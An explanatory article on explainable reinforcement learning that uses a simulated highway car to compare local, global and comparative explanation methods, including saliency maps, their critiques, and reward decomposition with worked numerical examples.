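# Local, global and comparative explanations of reinforcement-learning agents: why no single method suits every situation

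## Reinforcement-learning agents and why their behaviour is hard to explain

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action, and repeats this over many steps. It learns by trying actions and gradually favouring those that bring more numerical reward, without being given a list of correct actions. Researchers have trained agents to play games, control robots, drive simulated cars and plan medical treatments. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and even the people who trained it cannot tell by inspecting it why it acts as it does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers on this problem. The methods in those papers answer different questions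 about an agent, which is the main reason no single method suits every situation.

### The highway car

Many of these studies use the same example, a simulated car on a busy highway. Edouard Leurent released the software, highway-env, in 2018, and researchers still train agents in it, as *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) shows. The agent controls one car on a straight road with several lanes. At each step it takes one of five actions: left, right, faster, slower or idle, which leaves lane and speed as they are. Each action sets only a target lane or speed, and ordinary controllers then do the steering and accelerating. By default, according to Farama's documentation page *Highway*, the road has four lanes and fifty other vehicles, and each run, called an episode, lasts forty seconds with one decision a second.

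The agent chooses its action from a description of the situation, called the state. For the highway car, the state is a small table of numbers. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with five rows, one for the agent's own car and one for each of the four closest vehicles ahead. The five columns show whether the vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in each of those directions.

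After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. The designer decides what earns it. By default the car gains most from speed, a little from keeping to the right, and loses a point for crashing. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, changed these amounts to produce three agents with different driving habits:

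| What the reward is for | Default | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| High speed | 0.4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Right-most lane | 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Crash | −1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The car has no destination, so we cannot judge one of these agents correct and the others wrong by whether they arrive. This makes the highway a good environment for testing whether people can tell what an agent prefers. Participants also need almost no instruction to follow what they see, which is one reason Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) give in *ASQ-IT* for choosing the highway.

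Researchers model a problem of this kind as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

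"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, calls this a restriction on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The highway car meets this condition only roughly, since its table leaves out most of the traffic.

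The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy may name one action for each state or give every action a probability. A trace is a recording of the states and actions, in order, as the car drives, and a clip is a short stretch of a trace.

### From rewards to Q-values

An agent that took whichever action paid best at once would drive badly. What training aims at is the discounted return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

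G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The Q-value of an action applies this sum to one choice. It is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | first state s, first action a, policy π afterwards ]

E stands for the average over all the ways in which the traffic might develop.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. The car is in the right-hand lane behind a slow lorry, with three steps remaining. It receives a reward of 1 for changing lanes, 2 for each step in the right-hand lane and 4 for each step at full speed. The discount factor is 0.9, and the policy is to pull out and then accelerate.

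| First action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 (changes lane) | 4 (full speed) | 4 (full speed) | 1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 = 7.84 |
| Idle | 2 (right-hand lane) | 1 (changes lane) | 4 (full speed) | 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 6.14 |

Idling gives a higher immediate reward than moving left (2 against 1), but moving left has the higher Q-value, so an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value pulls out. The rows differ only in the first action. After that the car returns to its policy, so the Q-value for idling assumes that it overtakes one step later. If the car stayed behind the lorry for all three steps, the value would be 5.42.

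Now suppose another car is approaching fast in the left lane. Pulling out now carries a one-in-five chance of a crash, while waiting a second removes the danger. A crash costs 3 points and ends the episode. The Q-value of moving left falls to 0.8 × 7.84 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5.67, below that of idling, so the agent waits. Most of that drop comes from the rewards the agent would lose after a crash. The same holds for the agents of Amitai and colleagues, where the crash penalty is only 3 beside a reward of 8, but a crash also ends all further reward.

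A real agent does not calculate these sums from a known future. It learns estimates of them. In Q-learning, a common training method, it corrects one estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and "max" is the highest Q-value available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. Because the new estimate includes the Q-value of the next state, a reward for speed first raises the Q-value of accelerating and only later that of the lane change before it. The three agents in the first table used a neural network to estimate Q-values. It took in the 25 numbers of the state, passed them through two layers of 256 units, and output Q-values for the five actions. Those two layers alone contain more than 70,000 adjustable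 numbers.

### What a classifier lacks

A neural network that classifies photographs as cats or dogs is just as hard to interpret as one that controls a reinforcement-learning agent. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that a technique for explaining one classification often needs little change to explain one action in one state. But an agent makes a sequence of decisions rather than a single one, which adds further difficulties.

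A classifier in training learns the right label after each photograph, whereas an agent may receive no reward until many actions later, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) notes. Working out which of those actions deserve the credit is known as the credit assignment problem, and Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, count it among the sources of difficulty in the field. It makes behaviour hard to explain because the action that mattered may have brought no reward itself. In the lorry example, most of the value of pulling out comes from the two fast steps afterwards.

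The agent cannot supply the missing story either. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pedro Sequeira and Melinda Gervasio observe that a trained agent does not explicitly reason about its future when it selects an action. The network may contain a good estimate that left is worth 7.84. It need not contain anywhere the fact that this comes from overtaking a lorry. (Some agents do plan ahead with a model of their environment, and for them the point is weaker.)

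Each action also changes the states that follow. A wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph, but whether a car pulls out determines whether it then faces an open road or the back of a lorry. An explanation that points only to features of the present state can therefore miss what a person wants to know. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with an agent on a grid that has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. If someone asks why the agent moved right, the explanation could be a past event (it picked up the blue key some time ago), a future goal (the blue lock is in that direction), or a trade-off between two objectives (it prefers a quick route over risky ice to a slow, safe one).

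If the state has the Markov property, the policy needs only the present state to compute an action, so the blue key must already appear in that state and the past adds no further cause to the computation. But people often ask how the agent came to be in that state, which the history explains, or why the action has a high Q-value, which the future explains.

There are also too many states to inspect. The twenty positions and speeds in the highway car's table, even if each were rounded to one of ten levels, would allow 10²⁰ combinations. Most of these never occur on a road, but far too many remain to check one by one. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, rule out comparing two agents in every state for this reason. Watching the car drive is not a practical substitute. Amitai, Septon and Amir recorded 200 episodes per agent, each of up to 80 steps. At the default rate of one decision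 a second, 200 episodes of 80 steps would take almost four and a half hours to watch. Any account of the agent's general behaviour therefore has to rest on a sample, from stored traces or a simulator, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

### Four questions about one car

A passenger sees the car change lane and asks why it did so there. The passenger can tell very little from the action alone, because all three agents in the first table might make the same move in the same state. Agent 3 receives 8 points for the lane change itself. Agent 2 may be passing a slower vehicle, since it receives the most reward for speed. Agent 1, if the move is to the right, may be heading for the lane that gives it 8 points a step. A local explanation answers the passenger's question, so it has to distinguish between these cases, but it can do so without giving any idea of how the car behaves five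 minutes later.

Someone deciding whether to let the car onto the road needs to know how it usually drives. That requires a global explanation, one that covers many states. Good explanations of single actions do not simply add up to a global one, because some patterns are invisible in any one action. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to one query in ten. The song is an acceptable choice each time, and only its frequency is strange. A highway car that pulls out a little too readily would be similar. Each lane change might look defensible, and a passenger who asked about them one at a time would never find the fault.

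Amitai and Amir start from the case of a buyer choosing between two cars. They stress that often no choice is correct for every buyer, since one person puts safety first and another accepts some risk for a faster trip. They trained highway agents with different priorities of this kind, one to drive fast with a clear lane ahead, another to keep its distance from the nearest vehicles on all sides, and a third to drive fast in the right-most lane. The buyer needs a comparative explanation, which shows where the policies differ. Two separate descriptions may not show this, because competent drivers act much the same most of the time, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences.

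The last question is whether an update helped. It comes up after the purchase, when the manufacturer installs a new version or the car has adjusted to the owner's corrections. This too is a comparison of two policies. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) point out in *Assessing Policy Updates* that users tend to assume an update is an improvement, although it can leave the policy unchanged or make it worse. They define an update as helpful if V(new π) > V(old π), where V(π) is the expected return of policy π, calculated with rewards that reflect what this user cares about.

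A training run by Rachum and colleagues shows why the clause about the user's own rewards matters. Their highway car, trained with the default rewards, first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right. Its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37 in the first million steps and reached 0.85 by four million. It then learned to speed up and crashed more often, but its total reward still rose because the extra speed added more reward than the extra collisions took away. A passenger who cared mainly about safety would have preferred the earlier version.

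## How explanation methods are classified and what each is for

The four questions about the highway car differ in two respects. One is scope, or how much behaviour an explanation covers, from a single decision to the whole policy. The other is the number of policies: the passenger's question concerns one, and the buyer's concerns two. Together these distinctions give a grid with four cells:

| | One policy | Two policies |
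|---|---|---|
| One decision | "Why did the car pull out here?" A reward decomposition shows which kinds of reward made pulling out worthwhile. | "Why does this car pull out here when that one stays behind the lorry?" Two clips start from the same state and show what each car does. |
| Whole policy | "How does the car usually drive?" A policy summary presents a few clips that convey its general behaviour. | "How do these cars differ?" or "Did the update help?" A selection of paired clips covers states in which the policies choose differently. |

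Two methods in the same cell can leave different things unexplained. Reward decomposition and saliency maps, for example, both explain one decision of one policy. Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into the parts that come from each kind of reward. In the lorry example, pulling out has a Q-value of 7.84, of which 6.84 comes from speed and 1 from the lane change itself. A passenger who sees those numbers learns that the car pulled out mainly to go faster. A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of the input with the most effect on the agent's choice. It might show that the lorry mattered, but not what the car would gain by passing it.

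Comparisons often start from a disagreement state, in which two policies choose different actions. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) ran each policy separately from such a state for a set number of steps and looked at where the two agents ended up. *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023) gives a highway example in which two cars start from the same state, and one stays in the top lane while the other moves to the bottom lane. A single pair of clips like this explains one difference, so a buyer needs a selection of pairs to learn how the cars differ in general.

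Side-by-side clips can compare two actions by the same agent instead of two policies. Amitai also describes a method that shows a clip of what an agent did beside a simulation of the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the agent had taken another action in the same state. The viewer learns what difference the action made.

Researchers have paid much less attention to the right-hand column of the grid. Saulières found only two papers on comparing policies. That count is a little low, because it stops at 2024 and a 2022 paper by Bewley, Lawry and Richards on summarising and comparing agents appears under another heading. But there is still a clear imbalance, since policy summaries of all kinds account for 29 papers.

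### Comparing two agents is different from explaining a team

A buyer who compares two cars imagines each driving in the same traffic without the other. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn to act in one shared environment, and each agent's actions change the situation the others face. Suppose two cars have learned to let each other into a lane. One slows down because the other is about to move across, though an observer sees no reason for it. Comparing the cars' policies would not reveal the reason, because it lies in how the cars interact.

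In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Richard Dazeley, Peter Vamplew and Francisco Cruz consider two ways to control a team of agents. If one central policy controls the team, we can explain the team like a single agent whose action is a list of moves, one for each member. If each member decides for itself, an explanation of one member's behaviour has to treat the others' actions and messages as events that may have changed that member's goal.

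For a team of agents, a user may also ask how much each member contributed to the result. Shapley values, from game theory, measure a member's contribution by how the result changes when that member is removed from different coalitions. Saulières lists a 2022 paper by Heuillet and colleagues that estimates Shapley values for cooperating agents. The question doesn't apply to two cars that a buyer is comparing, because the cars have no joint result.

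### Other distinctions in use

An agent is intrinsically explainable if people can read its policy directly, such as a small decision tree or a short program. A post-hoc method explains an agent after training, usually one whose policy people can't read directly. *TREX* (2026) still presents this division, along with the division into local and global explanations, as a commonly used taxonomy.

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a trade-off between intrinsic models, which usually give accurate explanations but perform worse, and post-hoc methods, which preserve performance but make it harder to get a simple and satisfying explanation. One of their examples only partly fits this trade-off. Verma and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a readable program that drove like it. The network had faster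 lap times, but the program steered more smoothly, was less sensitive to noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks not used in training.

The racing program is also hard to classify. Puiutta and Veith call it intrinsic, whereas Saulières counts it as a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the agent's policy. In practice, the label matters less than whether the program or the network controls the car. If the program does, its text is the policy; otherwise it only describes the network and may be wrong about a particular action.

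Explanation methods also differ in which agents they can explain. A model-specific method works for only one type of model, while a model-agnostic method treats the agent as a black box and relies on its observed behaviour. Puiutta and Veith say that post-hoc methods are usually model-agnostic. Grad-CAM is an exception. It makes saliency maps after training by tracing an action back through the layers of a convolutional network, a kind of network common in image processing, so it cannot explain an agent that has no such network.

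Explanations can also be fixed or interactive. In a fixed explanation such as a policy summary, the user watches clips that someone else or an algorithm selected beforehand. Amitai describes an interactive tool in which the user enters a query about the clips they want, watches a few matches, and then refines the query. A newcomer can use a fixed summary without knowing what to look for, but an interactive tool is more useful to someone who already has a suspicion to check.

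### How the surveys sort the methods

These distinctions overlap, and researchers have combined them in different ways. Saulières concludes that the field has no agreed taxonomy. Puiutta and Veith borrowed theirs from research on classifiers, and it sorts methods by whether they are local or global and whether they are intrinsic or post-hoc. This also gives four categories, but none for comparing policies.

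Dazeley and colleagues divide existing methods into explanations of perception and explanations of action. For perception, a person might ask which features of the state led the car to pull out, or what would have to change for it to stay in lane. For action, they might ask why pulling out was better than waiting and what it led to. The larger framework, which follows a psychological model of how people explain behaviour, adds goals, shifting internal priorities, other people's expectations and outside events. Much of this has little use for the highway car, because its reward is fixed and there is no change of goal to explain.

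Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), whose paper is also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, wanted categories that suit reinforcement learning better. They sorted 49 papers on single agents into three groups:

- Feature importance: which parts of the state affected an action.
- Learning process and decision problem: which training experiences, or which components such as the reward, led to the behaviour.
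- Policy level: how the agent behaves over the long term.

One question in the group on the learning process is what in an agent's training made it behave as it did. Gottesman and colleagues (2020), for example, looked for the training experiences whose removal would most change the agent's Q-values. This question has no cell of its own in the grid of scope and number of policies.

In *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Amitai and Amir (2024) cover only explanations of whole policies. They divide these into readable representations of the policy or its decision problem, demonstrations of the agent at work, and logical rules that describe what the agent does.

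Saulières's survey, published in October 2026, is the newest and largest of these. It classifies methods by what they explain and how. It assigns 176 works to policies, 90 to single actions and only 13 to sequences of interactions. The policy count includes work with other aims, so it overstates how much effort has gone into explaining policies to people. For instance, of 20 papers on representing the decision problem in readable form, 11 did not have explanation as their main purpose.

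The surveys even place the same methods differently:

| Survey | Reward decomposition | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | Global, post-hoc | Both global and local, post-hoc |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Action | Action |
| Milani and colleagues | Learning process and decision problem | Feature importance |
| Saulières | Single action | Whole policy |

Decision trees appear in different categories because the whole tree describes the policy, while the path through it for one state explains one action. Saulières puts trees under policy because the readable policy is the main result and the explanation of an action follows from it. With reward decomposition, the designer splits up the reward for every state before training begins, but a user typically looks at the result for one state. Scope therefore depends on what a person is shown, so the same algorithm can provide explanations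 of more than one scope.

### Between one decision and the whole policy

Saulières's category of sequences covers methods that explain how a series of decisions led to an outcome. Suppose the highway car crashes twelve seconds after pulling out, and an investigator wants to know which of its twelve decisions made the difference. An explanation of the last action might show only that the car braked too late, and a summary of its usual driving might omit the crash. One sequence method, EDGE (Guo and colleagues, 2021), predicts the final reward of an episode and marks the time steps that mattered most, such as those that led to a defeat in the video game Pong.

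The scope of an explanation can therefore range from one action to the whole policy, with many possible stretches of behaviour in between. Saulières suggests that researchers have neglected these intermediate scopes because they took so much from work on classifiers, where the usual choice is between explaining one output and explaining the model.

Explanations of a single decision can also cover different lengths of time. Krajna and colleagues separate reactive explanations, which deal with the immediate moment, from proactive ones, which deal with longer-term consequences. For a car's decision to pull out, "There was a slow lorry ahead" is a reactive explanation, and "The car can now drive at full speed for the next two steps" is a proactive one.

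### What people use explanations for

The right cell depends on what somebody intends to do with the explanation:

| Purpose | Example | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating behaviour | "When might I have to take over?" | Whole policy, one agent |
| Debugging | "Which decision caused this crash?" or "Why does the new version brake here?" | One decision or a sequence, from one version or two |
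| Learning priorities | "Does it care more about speed or the right-hand lane?" | Several decisions that involve a trade-off, one agent |
| Choosing a product | "Which car should I buy?" | Whole policy, two agents |
| Deciding whether to rely on it | "Can I trust this action?" or "Can I trust this car?" | One decision or the whole policy, one agent |

Some purposes need more than one kind of explanation. A developer may find a fault by examining one decision, but then needs a wider view to find out how often it occurs. Amitai and Amir point out that developers, too, have reason to compare agents when they test different algorithms and settings. The form of an explanation also matters, because people without expertise may not understand low-level technical explanations, as Gajcin and Dusparic warn. An explanation that helps a developer may therefore be useless to a passenger with the same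 question.

A single decision rarely reveals an agent's priorities, because agents with different priorities can make the same move, as with the three highway agents. People learn more from states in which the car has to sacrifice one priority for another.

Puiutta and Veith note that global explanations lead people to trust a model, while local ones lead them to trust a particular prediction. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 doctors and other primary-care clinicians in two small studies of a prototype decision-support tool for choosing antidepressants, which was not a reinforcement-learning agent. The clinicians cared more about trusting the system as a whole. They had short appointments and wanted to decide once whether to trust the tool, instead of judging every prediction. They saw little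 use in charts of the features behind a prediction, which one of them called "a little random".

Amitai cites the study as evidence that clinicians prefer to understand the model as a whole at the beginning. That is right about the timing, but the clinicians mainly wanted proof that the tool worked, such as results from randomised trials. A trial can show that a tool helps patients without explaining how it behaves. The clinicians also became interested in individual predictions when these surprised them. One was puzzled by a high predicted risk that an apparently healthy, middle-aged patient would stop treatment. Another wanted to know whether the risk came from side effects or from a drug that did not work. The study had few participants, all from one medical centre, so it does not show how common these preferences are, but the same people did want general assurance at the start and a local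 explanation later.

### The case against a single explanation

This variety of purposes suggests that no single fixed explanation can serve every situation. The argument assumes that people have different questions about an agent, that an answer to one question does not determine the answer to another, and that people's attention is too limited for us to solve the problem by giving everyone every explanation at once.

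One answer does not determine another because the explanations people receive leave out most of the policy, so a car that pulls out too readily could go unnoticed. A complete description of a policy would determine every action the car takes, and two such descriptions would determine every difference between two cars.

Even a complete policy would leave some questions open. Two cars that choose the same action in every state have identical policies, but one may have learned to keep right because its reward includes points for doing so, and the other because it crashed less often there during training. The policy also would not show whether an update helped, because that depends on what the user values.

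How much the limit on attention matters has to be tested empirically. Milani and colleagues include cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires, among the measures of an explanation, but note that it is difficult to quantify. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within the field, only 55 include a user study, and only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. So for most methods, we cannot learn from the original papers which questions people can answer with them.

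There are two serious objections to the argument. If the policy itself were a short set of readable rules, one document might answer every question about what the car does, which would undermine the claim that one answer does not determine another. Alternatively, a conversational system might answer whatever each person asked, which is close to the integrated explanation that Dazeley and colleagues want to build. The claim would still hold in that case, but users would no longer have to choose a method themselves.

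## Explaining a single decision

A passenger who asks why the car pulled out may want to know which part of the traffic affected the choice, what advantage pulling out offered, or what would have happened if the car had stayed behind the lorry. Researchers have developed different methods to answer these questions, and each analyses one state at a time.

### Saliency maps

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps by blurring parts of what an agent sees. Their agents played Atari video games such as Pong and Breakout from screen images of 80 by 80 grey pixels. For each image, the network gives every action a score, and the agent is more likely to take an action with a higher score. The method finds out how much one spot in the image matters in three steps:

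1. Run the network on the original image and record the scores.
2. Blur a small area around the spot and run the network again.
3. Measure how far the scores have moved.

The formula for the last step is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

where I is the original image, I′ is the image blurred around the point (i, j), and π_u is the list of action scores. Suppose the scores for three actions are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0, the saliency of that point is ½ × (1² + 1² + 0²) = 1. If blurring an empty corner only changes the last score from 0 to 0.1, the saliency there is 0.005. Greydanus and colleagues did this for one point in every five pixels across and down, which makes 256 points per image, and laid the result over the game as patches of colour.

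They chose a blur because covering the spot with a grey square would add new edges and a new colour. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain. Their agents also estimate the expected return from the current state, and the same procedure shows which parts of the image affect that estimate. Blue marks where blurring changes the choice of action, and red marks where it changes the estimate.

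To test the method, the researchers trained an agent with a known flaw. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each image to encode the move an expert agent would make. One agent learned to copy the expert from images with correct hints, so it could rely on the hints and ignore the game. A normal agent saw random hints and had to learn from the game itself. Both agents reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

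The saliency maps showed the difference clearly. In a survey for the 2018 paper, 31 students watched the two agents play Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy:

| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose the normal agent rose from 11 to 18 out of 31. That is a useful improvement, but 13 students did not pick the right agent even though the maps showed the flaw. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so part of the gain could come from watching the same clips again. The flaw was also unusually easy to see in a map, because the hints had a fixed place at the top of the screen and no role in the game.

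Maps are harder to interpret when nobody knows in advance what the agent relies on. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. They may be right, but the method blurs only the current image, and the agent also has a memory of earlier ones. If it remembers where the ball was a moment ago, it may hardly react when the ball is blurred, even if it relies on the ball's position. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested their conclusion more directly.

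### The case against reading maps as explanations

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers rarely carry out such tests. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these went beyond describing where the agent was focusing and tried to explain what it had learned. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

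They then tested three such explanations, using a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can change the state of the game and let the software redraw the screen. One was the popular idea that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the highlight should move with the tunnel when the whole wall shifts sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

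The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the score display about as strongly as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way around the board. To test this, Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but the highlight on the score stayed nearly the same. Enemies also seemed to light up when they came close to the player. However, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and moving the enemies by hand had almost no effect on their saliency.

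These results undermine people's interpretations of the maps more than the maps themselves. Altering the score did affect the agent's play, as the highlight suggested, but the map could not show how the agent used the score. An agent might also have learned to exploit a tunnel in only one part of the wall, in which case the general claim about tunnels would be wrong even though the map was right about that image.

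Another criticism of the maps is that blurred patches never occur in a real game, so the network's reaction to them may reveal little about how it handles images that do occur. Atrey and colleagues concluded that people should use saliency maps to form hypotheses and then test them by changing the game. Such hypotheses can be useful. In the 2018 paper, maps of a weak Ms Pac-Man agent suggested that it was ignoring the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

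### Attempts to improve the maps

Later work has tried to make saliency maps easier to check. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network, VisionMask, to draw a map for each action. During training, VisionMask covers everything outside the highlighted region with background and shows the result to the agent, which should still choose the same action. It then hides the highlighted region instead, and the agent should have no preference between actions. A penalty on large regions prevents the network from highlighting the whole image.

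The researchers compared VisionMask with blur-based maps by measuring how often the agent chose the same action when it saw only the highlighted parts:

| Environment | Maps by Greydanus and colleagues | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| Ms Pac-Man | 46.1% | 98.7% |
| Enduro (car racing) | 27.4% | 98.7% |
| Super Mario Bros. | 16.9% | 95.9% |

VisionMask had a large advantage here because its training optimises almost exactly this measure, while the blur-based maps were not designed as masks. On the highway, the two methods were also close on two other measures, which track the agent's confidence in its action as pixels are added or removed in order of importance. In a survey of 63 people, more than 89% said VisionMask's maps were helpful, but the survey did not test what they had understood.

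Zuo and colleagues also removed highlighted objects from a few images to see whether the agent's action changed. In Enduro, the agent sped up once the car in front was gone. This is much closer to the test Atrey and colleagues wanted, although it changes only the image and not the underlying game.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses saliency maps to measure systematically what agents attend to. This makes the maps less dependent on one viewer's impression, but a person still has to decide what a highlighted object means to the agent. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out the more basic difficulty that nobody knows the true reason for an ordinary deep network's decision, so there is nothing to check a saliency map against. The 2018 work could confirm a map only in the case with the planted hint pixels. The 2026 paper therefore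 proposes the Atari console itself, whose workings are fully known, as a test case for explanation methods.

Saliency maps also need an image. Zuo and colleagues trained a highway agent on images of the road, but the three agents of Amitai and colleagues receive a table of 25 numbers. Researchers can explain the decisions of such agents with LIME, a method from work on classifiers. LIME changes the numbers slightly many times, records how the agent responds, and fits a weighted sum to the responses, giving the most influence to states closest to the original. A large weight on the distance to the vehicle ahead would suggest that this number mattered to the choice. SHAP, a related method, uses Shapley values to divide credit for the choice among the numbers. Saulières lists 32 works that explain single actions with saliency maps, 13 that use SHAP and three that use LIME.

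### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition shows what the car stood to gain from an action. The designer divides the reward into types that people can understand, such as speed, the right-hand lane and crashes, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type. If C is the set of types, then

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), summed over every type c in C

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over every type c in C

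The second line follows from the first because a Q-value is an average over sums of future rewards, so we can add up the speed rewards, the lane rewards and the crash penalties separately and then combine them. This works only if we calculate every part for the same future driving. If we calculated the speed part for a car that accelerates at every later step, and the lane part for a car that keeps right, their sum would describe a journey that no car could make. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes how to learn the parts with SARSA, a training method that meets this condition because it updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next.

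In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) built reward decomposition into the network of their highway agents. After its shared layers, the network splits into three output heads, one for each type of positive reward. Each head is a final layer that produces five Q-values, one per action, so the network outputs 15 numbers. The agent adds the three values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The user sees the separate values as a bar chart.

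Here is an example with invented numbers for a car that has heads for speed, the right-hand lane and crashes. It is choosing between moving right and going faster:

| Action | Speed | Right lane | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Faster | 6 | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Difference | −4 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The car moves right because 6 is more than 4. An ordinary agent would have produced only these two totals. The bars show that the agent predicts moving right will trade a good deal of speed for a better lane and a lower risk of crashing.

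The car moved right because that action had the lower crash risk. Without the crash values, both actions would score 7, since the gain from the lane exactly cancels the loss of speed. The passenger can only see this by comparing the two actions. The lane bar is the tallest one for "right", so a passenger who looked at that action alone might conclude that the lane was the reason for the move.

The last row of the table is such a comparison. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it a reward difference explanation and writes it as Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂), where each Q is a list of values, one for each reward type. This list becomes hard to read with ten or twenty types, so Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues also proposed a shorter version in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Their minimal sufficient explanation keeps the smallest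 set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In the example, the lane advantage of 4 only equals the speed disadvantage of 4, so the explanation must also include the crash advantage. If the lane advantage were 5, it would be enough alone.

The bars show expected future rewards, so −3 for crashes reflects the risk of a crash, not one that has already happened. If the penalty for a crash were 10 points, −3 would correspond to roughly a 30% chance of one, ignoring the discount. The crash bar also leaves out some of what the car would lose. In the lorry example, most of the loss from a possible crash was the reward that the car would miss afterwards, which a decomposition would show as shorter bars for speed and lane changes. A passenger who looked only at the crash bar would greatly underestimate how much the danger affected the decision. The highway agents of Amitai and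 colleagues had no crash bar, since their three heads covered only the positive rewards.

A decomposition by type also leaves out when the rewards will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the Q-value by future time step instead. In the lorry example, this would split the 7.84 for pulling out into 1 now, 3.6 at the next step and 3.24 at the step after that. The passenger would see that most of the benefit comes later, but not that it comes from speed.

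The biggest practical limitation is that the agent has to learn this way from the start. The designer must have separate rewards and give the network its extra heads before training, so someone who buys a finished car with an ordinary network cannot switch the bars on. Another model could be trained afterwards to estimate the separate values, but the car would not have used those estimates to decide.

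In return, the bars have much higher fidelity than a map made after training, because they come from the calculation that selects the action. The heads do not seem to hurt performance. Researchers first used them to make learning faster, and Septon and colleagues found that their highway agents learned about as well with them as without. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to actor-critic agents, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates their value. They used the separate estimates to find out why training was going wrong.

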